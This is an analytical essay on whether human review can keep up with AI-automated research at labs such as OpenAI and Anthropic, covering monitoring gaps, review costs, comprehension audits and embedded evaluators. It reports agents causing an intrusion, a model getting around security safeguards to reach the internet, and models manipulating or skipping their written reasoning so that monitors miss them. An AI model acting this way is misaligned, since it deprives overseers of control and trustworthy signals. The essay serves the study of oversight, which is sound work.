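Searching on a schedule helps only with the records that the search includes. OpenAI's monitors covered most of its internal use of coding agents but not the tests that went wrong. Anthropic's first search missed some tests with internet access, and its February risk report had left out the contractor platforms. These gaps were hard to see because the companies measured coverage against only the activity they knew about. If a lab monitors 95 percent of the activity it knows about, but knows about only 80 percent of all activity, it monitors 76 percent of the total.

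Unlisted work may also be more dangerous than the rest. Staff who do not know that a test has internet access will not secure the connection or include the test when they search for tests with internet access. To find such gaps, a lab needs a separate measure of how much work its models did. For example, it could compare its transcripts with the computing time its models used and investigate any hours without a matching transcript.

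Outsiders can also press for this. After Anthropic reported the first three incidents, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress asked the company which models, tests and dates the 141,006 runs covered, and whether it could now confirm that there were no other incidents. Any such confirmation would have been wrong, because the fourth incident had happened in January.

#### Incidents that nobody has found

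Published incidents include only those that someone found and a company chose to disclose. Several discoveries in 2026 also depended on earlier ones. Hugging Face noticed an intrusion, which helped OpenAI identify its own agents as the cause. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and preparing records for METR led Anthropic to the fourth incident. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, Anthropic might have found its incidents much later or not at all. The Next Web reports that after discovering the disabled filter, Anthropic concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

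The delays that labs publish therefore probably understate how long it takes to find an incident, because the slowest cases are still missing from the figures. Suppose a lab has one incident a month and a 10 percent chance each month of finding each incident it has not yet found. Each incident then takes ten months to find on average. But after a year, the lab will have found only five or six of the 12, with an average delay of just under four months.

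Labs also choose which of the failures they find to publish. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomes how much Anthropic revealed voluntarily, but his favourable view assumes that the company is not leaving out the worst. A lab that searches hard and publishes what it finds will appear to have more failures than one that does neither, so a count of published incidents is a poor way to compare the safety of labs' research.

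## What review costs a lab in speed

A lab can search its old records while other work goes on, but work that needs approval has to wait for it. By Amdahl's law, that wait matters more as the rest of the research gets faster. If review takes a share s of a project's time and everything else becomes k times faster, the project as a whole speeds up by a factor of

**1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)**

Suppose a project takes ten working days, two of them for review, so review's share of the time, s, is 0.2. If agents do the other eight days' work ten times faster, that work takes 0.8 days. The whole project then takes 2.8 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast as before. Even if the agents worked instantly, review would still take two days, so the project would be at most five times as fast.

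| Speed of everything except review | Review's share of the project | Overall speed-up | Speed-up with half as much review | Extra speed from halving review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20% | 1 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 2 times | 33% | 1.7 | 2 | 20% |
| 10 times | 71% | 3.6 | 5.6 | 56% |
| 100 times | 96% | 4.8 | 9.3 | 93% |

Before automation, a lab that halved its review became 11 percent faster. Once agents do the rest of the work 100 times faster, the same cut nearly doubles the lab's speed. Labs therefore have more reason to cut review as AI produces more work that needs it.

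The formula sometimes overstates how much review slows a project. Engineers can start another project while a colleague reviews the last one, unless the next step depends on the result. Experiments also need computer time, which agents cannot shorten as easily as coding. If experiments take 40 percent of the original project and don't get faster, halving review time increases speed by only 19 percent instead of 56. OpenAI expects computing to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks disappear.

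Review can also save time by catching a mistake before anyone builds on it. If it takes two days per project and prevents a failure in one project out of ten, it saves time overall when each failure would have wasted more than 20 days. Repeating a project used to take eight days of work and now takes less than one, so catching an ordinary mistake saves less time than it did. Review still saves a lot of time when the mistake would have spoiled a long training run. This calculation leaves out the harm a flawed model might do to other people.

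### How OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down

On 20 July 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and then restored it with extra restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, on its latest models intended for release. Other research continued. Most of the reinforcement learning on Astra-class models between 20 July and 6 August was meant to test the new safety and security measures.

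On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure systems because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that computing for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the following week. Computing for other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing in the analysis, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

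If a lab can run other models on the same chips, restricting its most worrying model does little to slow its research. The lab therefore gives up less than it might seem, but reviewers may have as much new work to check as before.

OpenAI's figures cover one week and one type of training. They measure computing, not the value of the research, and the replacement experiments may have been less useful than the ones they displaced. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with researchers moving their work to other models. The figures also don't show whether people checked anything more carefully in the meantime. The company released Astra in early September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), less than four weeks after imposing the August restrictions. Later that month it delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around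 security safeguards and reached the internet, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and says no incident prompted the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is better evidence than OpenAI's that a lab can make good use of a delay, although Anthropic might have found many of those issues without one.

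The company will also wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier-advancing model to help build more capable ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days. The wait delays research by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 20 percent faster, researchers using the old one for 14 days would get as much done as they would in under 12 days with the new one, so the lab loses a little over two days. With a 90-day wait, it would lose 15.

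Nobody has to read or understand anything during the 14 days. Bodkin and colleagues would give staff two months to regain their understanding of an important system. Amodei's recommended wait would be long enough for that, but the one Anthropic adopted would not.

### What labs spend on safety

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) adds that AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent in the same week. The two categories may overlap, since agents also do safety research.

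The 6 percent is a share of research computing in one week and excludes computing that serves customers. IT之家 reports Anthropic's warning that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model, so the figure understates the company's safety effort. The figure is also almost useless as a measure of human review. An engineer who spends a day reading code uses hardly any computing, so a lab could double its human review or abolish it while barely changing the figure.

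In *AI*, a newsletter post on Amodei's plans, Parekh (2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Many of them will build defences rather than review other people's work, but a lab that wants more careful reviewers needs people with similar experience.

Computing figures are more useful for checking whether a lab has slowed down. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing and publish the share that goes to making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent, while 51 percent goes to serving customers. Under such a rule, a lab could not comply with a slowdown by moving capability research from one model to another, as OpenAI's researchers may have done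 in August. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that companies could cheat under their basic method, but they think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

### Slowing down so that people can keep up

If people must understand and approve all of a lab's work, the lab can produce only as much as they can read. Some programmers already limit the work they take in. In *The Final Bottleneck*, the software developer Armin Ronacher (2026) describes an open-source project, Pi, that automatically closes pull requests from untrusted contributors. Another project, OpenClaw, had more than 2,500 pull requests waiting. Ronacher argues that machines cannot be held accountable, so whoever answers for their output has to be able to understand it, however fast they produce it.

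Amodei's argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is about danger more than accountability. He wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The Hugging Face incident also alarmed him, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

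He believes that slowing down to gain an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study. The usual objection is that a lab would not know what to do with the time. He thinks this was right in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act for long by themselves, and studying them would have revealed little about the dangers.

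His plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside each lab, common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. The plan would give people more time to check AI-made work, but none of its steps requires them to understand it. Bodkin and colleagues make that stricter demand.

Many of the people doing the research want at least the option of slowing down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports on "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that staff of the leading labs published on 28 July 2026. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by Clark, an Anthropic co-founder). Their reason is that society may need to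 "buy time to address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They did not ask labs to slow down immediately, which probably made the statement easier to sign.

Competition is the main obstacle. In the ten-day example, a lab that reviews everything needs 2.8 days per project, while a rival that reviews nothing needs 0.8. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they cooperated. Anthropic used this argument in February 2026, when it dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Jared Kaplan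 as saying that stopping alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone".

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since slowed some of their work without waiting for rivals, so competition does not rule out every delay. Parekh relays Amodei's view that six weeks is a long time when the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not mind, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. Neither company has shown that it would accept a delay long enough to lose its position.

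In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) partly answers this objection by proposing legislation that would include a speed limit on self-improvement. He still rejects a complete stop because he thinks that authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first, and that such AI can be built safely.

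Other critics doubt that any problem justifies slowing down. Giansiracusa, quoted by Scientific American, saw no cause for concern and thought progress might or might not speed up. METR has since estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. That addresses the doubt about speed, but not how much danger the extra speed brings.

### Supervising by exception

In a February 2026 study of how people use coding agents, Anthropic argued that requiring people to approve every action adds friction without clear benefit. It suggested that people instead watch the work and step in when something looks wrong.

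IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions its agents made in August 2026. If a person spent five seconds approving each one, a billion decisions would take about 1.4 million hours, or a month's work for roughly 8,700 people. Even that many people might not stop most of the harmful commands, since Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous ones. The company's real-time monitor blocked about 0.002 percent of the decisions, or some 20,000.

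A separate system that examines finished work flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and roughly the 50 most urgent, or one in 2,000, go to human reviewers. If each took an hour, one person could read all 50 in little more than a week. Anthropic could have people read many more, including some chosen at random from those the system did not flag.

Supervision by exception depends on the system that picks the exceptions, and one of the main ways to pick them, monitoring models' written reasoning, is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in September that the company can rely on it less and less. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) summarises his reasons, which are that advanced models can manipulate this reasoning and sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. Pachocki expects progress in AI to depend increasingly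 on how far labs can trust their monitoring. If so, supervising by exception could also slow a lab down, because it would have to stop and improve its monitors.

A lab could also have people approve only the steps that are hard to undo, such as starting a large training run. The table applies the earlier formula to a lab that reviews only some of its projects, assuming it does its projects one after another.

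| Share of projects that people review | Speed-up if other work is 10 times faster | Speed-up if other work is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| One in ten | 10 | 36 |
| None | 12.5 | 125 |

When work other than review is ten times faster, a lab that reviews a tenth of its projects gets most of the available speed. Dropping review altogether would make it only a quarter faster, which is a good argument for keeping people on the most important decisions. When the other work is 100 times faster, however, reviewing even a tenth of projects slows the lab by a factor of about three and a half, so it would again be under pressure to drop review.

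### Research without human inspection

Some people would let the work go ahead without human inspection. Lu and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) and the company Recursive have pursued a closed loop in which AI systems both carry out AI research and assess it.

Programmers have gone furthest in dropping human review. In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026) explains why he no longer reads any of the code his agents write. He admits that this isn't safe, but accepts the risk in exchange for the speed he gets from having AI write the code. In his experience, most human review was about style and egos, though some of it caught bugs. An AI model can review a change as many times as he wants to pay for, and an agent can fix what it finds, so bugs are less of a problem for him than they used to be.

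Martin relies on several other checks. Automatic rules block mistakes that AI models often make, such as duplicated code. Different models then review each change. Some are given only the change, and others are given the whole program or just the requirements. Martin writes the requirements himself and tries out the finished program as a user would. For a service that reports live football scores, he would check that the scores match the games, that answers arrive quickly and that no passwords leak.

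So Martin has moved human review from the code to the requirements and the finished program, and he keeps it separate from the agents that do the work. This suits software whose behaviour a user can test. If the football scores are wrong, someone will notice and an agent can repair the service the same day. A flaw in a model's training data is harder to notice through use and harder to repair.

Martin recognises that different models can all be wrong at once if the requirements are wrong, and he has not fully solved how to keep requirements accurate at this speed. He also regrets that programmers no longer learn the code by reviewing it or keep track of what their colleagues are building. At an AI lab, that would leave fewer people able to step in when a monitor raises an alarm.

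His strongest point is that human review was never as good as people remember, and the experiments with planted errors support him. A lab that replaced careless reading with good automatic checks might catch more ordinary bugs, but it would also have to rely on those checks to stop a model trying to get past them.

### Whether automated safety research can restore the balance

The conflict between speed and oversight would matter less if AI also sped up safety research. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could work on alignment and on defences against dangerous AI. Pachocki considers the need to build defences the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Kahn finds this circular, since the proposed answer to the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI. The argument may still hold, because a model could be useful for defence before it is dangerous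 itself, but the defences would have to be ready before dangerous models are.

OpenAI writes that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace", and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. It also says it does not yet know how to reach fully automated self-improvement safely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and isn't clearly on track to get one (Fortune, 2026). These companies have commercial reasons to sound confident, which makes their doubts more credible.

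The speed formula suggests one reason safety research could fall behind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human judgement takes 20 percent of the time in capability research and 50 percent in safety research, where it is often harder to tell whether a result is right. If agents do everything else ten times faster, capability research speeds up by a factor of 3.6 and safety research by only 1.8, so the pace of safety research relative to capability research falls by about half.

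A lab could try to compensate by doubling the resources for safety research. Raising safety's share of research computing from 6 to 12 percent looks feasible, but it would not supply the human judgement that takes up most of the time. The lab would need more people who can make those judgements, or fewer capability results for them to deal with.

Some safety work is easier to automate. According to Parekh, Anthropic's own models did much of the work of finding those 18,000 security issues. Engineers can often confirm a security flaw by showing that an attack works, so they don't have to trust the model's reasoning. Confirming that a new training method has made a model honest is much harder.

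Errors could also accumulate if each model helps to align the next. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, Anthropic warns that under full self-improvement, rare cases of misalignment might grow "more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". Requiring people to confirm each model's safety results before it helps to align the next could stop this accumulation, but full self-improvement would remove that step.

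Anthropic gives safety research a small head start by making capability teams wait 14 days to use a new model that safety and security teams may use immediately. But people have had the least time to test the newest model, so they have less reason to trust the safety work it does. Amodei's proposed legislation would go further by barring labs from training or releasing more capable models unless safety and security improved to match. Labs could no longer count on safety research catching up later, but someone would still have to judge whether the improvements were real.

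## Testing whether human oversight is real

An approval on a pull request looks the same whether the engineer spent two days reviewing the change or two seconds. A lab that gives up speed for human review needs to know how well the review works, and so do outsiders who have to trust the lab. They can count the faults that reviewers missed, plant faults to see who notices, or question the people who approved the work.

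### Counting and planting faults

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose "oversight effectiveness retrospectives" in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. The lab looks up how much human and automated review each discovered fault received, and reports the rate of faults and the time to discovery by severity. Suppose someone finds, six weeks after the merge, that the engineer's faster training code mishandles long documents. The retrospective would record that a colleague approved the change in four minutes, that the automated reviewer raised no objection, and that the fault went undiscovered for 42 days.

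With a few hundred such records, a lab could compare changes that people read closely with changes they barely looked at, but the comparison can be misleading. Suppose the lab finds 40 faults in 2,000 closely read changes and 60 in 6,000 others. The closely read changes have twice the fault rate, 2 percent against 1 percent, perhaps only because the lab sends its riskiest changes to its best reviewers. To measure the effect of close reading, the lab would have to randomly choose which changes in an ordinary set get it.

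Chan and colleagues rate retrospectives as the most work of the measures of oversight they recommend to companies. They suggest that companies start by tracking where they use AI in high-stakes decisions, how researchers divide their time, and what their AI agents have permission to do. They also recommend reading the measures together. If a company uses AI for more high-stakes decisions while faults in AI-made work become more common, that is more worrying than either trend alone.

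Retrospectives cover only the faults that someone eventually found. A lab can avoid this problem by planting faults itself. Chan and colleagues propose "oversight red-teaming", in which a lab directs an AI system to subvert its research, for example by sabotaging experiments, and checks whether its normal oversight detects this. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the proposal mainly tests automated oversight, not whether the people involved understand the work.

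A lab could test its human reviewers the way the medical journals did. If it planted 60 faults over three months and reviewers caught 18, their detection rate would be about 30 percent, give or take 12 points. If only 20 of the faults were in configuration files, the margin of error for those files would be about 20 points, so a lab that wants to learn which kinds of fault its reviewers miss has to plant many more. It also has to keep planted faults out of real training runs, even when a reviewer approves them. Reviewers who know that some changes are traps will probably read more carefully. That would raise the measured rate, but the lab would benefit from the extra care as long as the tests continued.

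Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish such figures for its human reviewers. According to Bodkin and colleagues' inventory, both companies report on productivity and on AI's part in research. Anthropic also reports on its ability to oversee agents and step in, and OpenAI on how often people intervene. The inventory contains no fault rate for reviewed work and no time to discovery. Neither company has proposed a value for any of these measures at which it would limit its use of AI.

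Tests with planted problems exist for automated monitors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on evaluations of the company's automated monitoring. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher working inside Anthropic acted as a misbehaving agent and got past the existing monitors with modest effort, though monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. The closest equivalent for human reviewers is Anthropic's study of dangerous commands in permission prompts, but its subjects were paid testers rather than the company's own engineers.

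### How a comprehension audit works

A lab that measures fault rates also has to decide how many faults are too many. In a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite, 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but researchers doubted that anyone could define an effective red line for it. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, which use human understanding as the red line. If nobody responsible for a piece of work can explain it, the lab has to stop using it until someone can.

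An audit covers a "contribution", a unit of work that changes the lab's products or beliefs, such as a new dataset, a change to the training method, or an experiment and its conclusion. A contribution may consist of hundreds of commits across many pull requests, or of hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, however much AI did, so an engineer can't avoid an audit by saying that agents handled the details.

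The auditors work inside the lab for months and get training similar to that of new technical staff. They follow code changes, experiments and upcoming releases, and choose contributions that are important or novel, or that show signs that nobody read them. They should also choose some at random to track trends. If they pick the faster training code, for example, they read the code, the experimental results and the decision records without telling the engineer. They may use AI to prepare, but they have to learn enough to lead the discussion themselves. If the work is low-risk or clearly well understood, they can drop the audit and write a short report explaining why, unless the contribution was part of the random sample.

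The engineer hears about the audit only when the auditors schedule the meeting, and the deadline for holding it is too soon for anyone to learn the work from scratch. If the team misses the deadline, the auditors record "Unable to Assess" and the work goes on hold until the meeting takes place, so the team gains nothing by stalling.

The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. The auditors could ask the engineer which data the old and new code were trained on, what kind of damage the quality measure would miss, and why the agent reported this run out of the twelve in its log. The contributors may use AI to find and display parts of the work, but not to analyse it or answer questions for them. They also have to say if they learned something only after approving the work, because the audit tests what they understood at the time.

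Someone in the room must have an adequate answer to each important question, though no one person has to know everything. Bodkin and colleagues ask for thorough understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the research process, and good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. They don't expect contributors to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field knows, so a team can pass the test without knowing what its new model has learned.

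The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass that requires fixes, or a failure. A single critical gap in understanding results in a failure. The lab must then pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. Without this rule, a lab could use a model for months before anyone had to explain it. After repeated failures, the team's whole unit loses its authority to release systems and must withdraw the affected releases. The team can appeal to a review board, but the pause continues during the appeal.

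### How many audits a lab needs

Auditors can't examine everything, so the number of audits determines what kind of problem they are likely to find. Let f be the share of contributions that would fail an audit. A randomly chosen contribution passes with probability 1 − f, and n of them all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to the wanted chance D and solving for n gives

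**n = ln(1 − D) ÷ ln(1 − f)**

If 10 percent of contributions would fail and the auditors want a 90 percent chance of seeing a failure, they need ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.9) ≈ 21.9, or 22 audits. The table gives the numbers Bodkin and colleagues calculate and adds a failure rate of 1 percent, using the same formula.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of seeing a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
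|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

A modest number of audits is enough to discover that staff have widely stopped understanding their work, which is the danger the audits are meant to address. To find one badly understood change among a hundred with so few audits, auditors have to use clues, such as suspiciously fast approvals.

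By the same arithmetic, if 22 randomly chosen contributions all pass, a lab can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 13 percent of all its contributions would fail.

The formula assumes that the outcome of one audit doesn't affect the odds of the next. This holds if auditors draw at random from all the lab's work, but learning a new system takes time, so they will be tempted to do several audits in the same team. Suppose a lab has 40 equally productive teams, and four of them understand none of their work. If the auditors do all 22 audits in four randomly chosen teams, they have only about a 36 percent chance of including a bad one, rather than the 90 percent the formula gives.

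Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. If each meeting lasted 90 minutes and four contributors attended, 150 staff hours would cover 25 meetings. With one meeting per audit, each audit would take about 40 auditor hours, most of it preparation. The 53 full-time reviewers in the earlier staffing example do 1,000 hours of close reading in about four days, so a pilot takes little time compared with reading everything. At 40 hours each, the 230 audits needed to detect a 1 percent failure rate would take 9,200 hours, or about five auditors working for a year.

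### Cramming, capture and blame

Staff might learn the work only after they hear it will be audited. The short notice makes this harder, and auditors can follow up on answers that sound rehearsed. They can also look for records from the time of approval, though these are weaker evidence than they used to be because an agent can write a convincing account of a design decision that no person considered. Audits would still be useful if some teams crammed, but auditors would need more of them. If half of the teams that should fail crammed successfully, a true failure rate of 10 percent would look like 5 percent, and auditors would need 45 audits instead of 22. Cramming would also leave someone who understood the audited contribution, but unaudited contributions would be understood no better than before.

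The auditors might also become too friendly with the lab. They would spend months among its staff and would know that failing a team could delay a release. Bodkin and colleagues recommend rotating auditors, excluding anyone who worked on the contribution or supervised it, and having a separate board oversee their performance. The board could go further and test the auditors by occasionally sending them a team that had no part in the work and had studied it for two days. Auditors who passed such a team would be too lenient or too easy to fool.

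Scapegoating is harder to prevent. An engineer may fail to understand a change because managers expected eight times as much code as before, but the engineer is the one who has to sit in the meeting. Bodkin and colleagues say that a failed audit should not lead to discipline or a worse performance review, and that an executive should be responsible for fixing the problem. Coworkers will still know who was in the meeting when a release stopped. The lab could also satisfy the auditors by having one engineer study one contribution, without reducing the volume of code that caused the failure. Under the proposal, only a wider pattern of failures would force the lab to change how it works.

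Nobody has yet tried these audits at an AI lab, so we don't know how many contributions would fail or whether two groups of auditors would give the same team the same grade. Shen and Tamkin's quiz on the Trio library is somewhat encouraging, because it revealed large differences in understanding when people were questioned without AI. A pilot could have separate auditors grade recordings of the same meetings, then check whether work that passed turned out to have fewer faults.

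That last check matters because a reviewer can understand a change without noticing what is wrong with it. An engineer could correctly explain the design of the faster training code and still miss a weakness that an agent hid in a configuration file. A lab would need to plant faults to measure whether reviewers catch such weaknesses, but that alone wouldn't show whether anyone could repair the system after an alarm.

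### What METR concluded about Anthropic's risk reports

People outside a lab can't run any of these tests unless the lab gives them access. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much that access matters.

| Review | Subject | What METR could examine | Conclusion about catastrophic risk | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Automated research, February report | The report and some non-public material | Very low, as Anthropic said | The report's evidence did not establish this |
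| 20 October | Misaligned models, August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Probably low, as Anthropic said | Anthropic's methods might not detect a higher risk |
| 5 November | Automated research, August report | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Low, as Anthropic said | The models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion each time, but in May it did so largely because of evidence outside the report. This evidence was METR's own tests of the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in an important field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. Besides the weaknesses in the staff survey, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that the argument left out the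 danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could do all of it. METR then wrote a second version of its review to reflect corrections it expected Anthropic to make. In that version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

The October review examined the risk that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe it as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If they are right about why the risk was low,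 that reason will weaken as the models improve, and Anthropic will have to depend more on monitoring and review.

Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples the company had left out of the public report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions.

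METR had much more access for the November review, but it reports that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remained uncertain how to interpret it as a whole. Greater access also exposes outside reviewers to more confidential material, so they may be able to publish a smaller share of what they learn.

In the three reviews, METR assessed arguments about risk, and human review was at most one part of those arguments. None of the reviews was designed to measure how well Anthropic's engineers understand the code they approve.

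### Evaluators with employee-like access

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can no longer veto the publication of their conclusions but can still require METR to remove some sensitive material. Jurkovic and colleagues did their October review under the old terms because they had agreed to it before the announcement.

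Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for such access. Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release, and no test at that stage could have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether a lab's monitors cover all the model's uses. Apollo is one of the organisations that would do this work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the incidents of 2026 support the argument. OpenAI's monitors did not cover the tests that went wrong there, and nobody could have learned that by examining the model.

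An evaluator inside the lab could also use its existing logs to check whether reviewers spend long enough on each change to read it. At 300 lines an hour, a 600-line change takes two hours to read. A reviewer who approves it five minutes after opening it can't have read it closely, unless a machine generated most of the lines. A reviewer who approves it after two hours may not have read it closely either, because they may have spent the time on something else. The share of changes approved impossibly fast would therefore be a minimum for the share that nobody read properly.

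Six people could do little more than sample. If an audit takes 40 hours, the 230 audits needed to detect a 1 percent failure rate would occupy all six for about ten months, and they have many other risks to assess.

#### OpenAI's narrower terms

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give evaluators employee-level access too. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise, because each evaluator receives only the access that OpenAI considers necessary for its study. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run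 and the agreed access.

Apollo's terms are the most relevant to human review. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

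This rule protects employees who speak freely, and it may also stop Apollo from publishing a misunderstanding. But a comprehension audit consists mostly of conversations, which are among the best evidence of whether people understand what they approve. If auditors working under these terms found that nobody could explain a change to the training code, they would need OpenAI to confirm that finding before publishing it.

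#### Independence and authority

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers "No". METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

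The objection about authority is hard to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors are backed by a regulator's legal powers, while METR can only publish or leave. METR's record on independence is better than Gyges's answer suggests. It has repeatedly told the public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, including when the company could have blocked the review. Anthropic requires evaluators to be expert and independent, which includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate. Such financial rules do not address friendship, though, and few people have both the expertise to evaluate these systems and no friends who build them. A lab could reduce the problem by using several evaluators with different backgrounds. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun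 discussions with Hugging Face.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing AI before the science can support it. An accountant checks a company's books against established rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and labs seldom make claims precise enough for anyone to verify. She therefore wants the evidence to be open, so that outsiders don't have to rely on somebody's private judgement. Human review is easier to audit, because an auditor can plant a fault and see whether the reviewer catches it, and can check, more roughly, whether an engineer can explain a change. It is still as uncertain as Cotra says how much a good result reduces the risk of losing control of AI.

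### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Bodkin and colleagues observe that the Act doesn't clearly specify how much those people have to understand.

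The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, along with AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. It does not include writing the code that trains another model. The Act also exempts research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they go on the market or into service. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under either timetable, Article 14 does not require the engineer's colleague to read the pull request.

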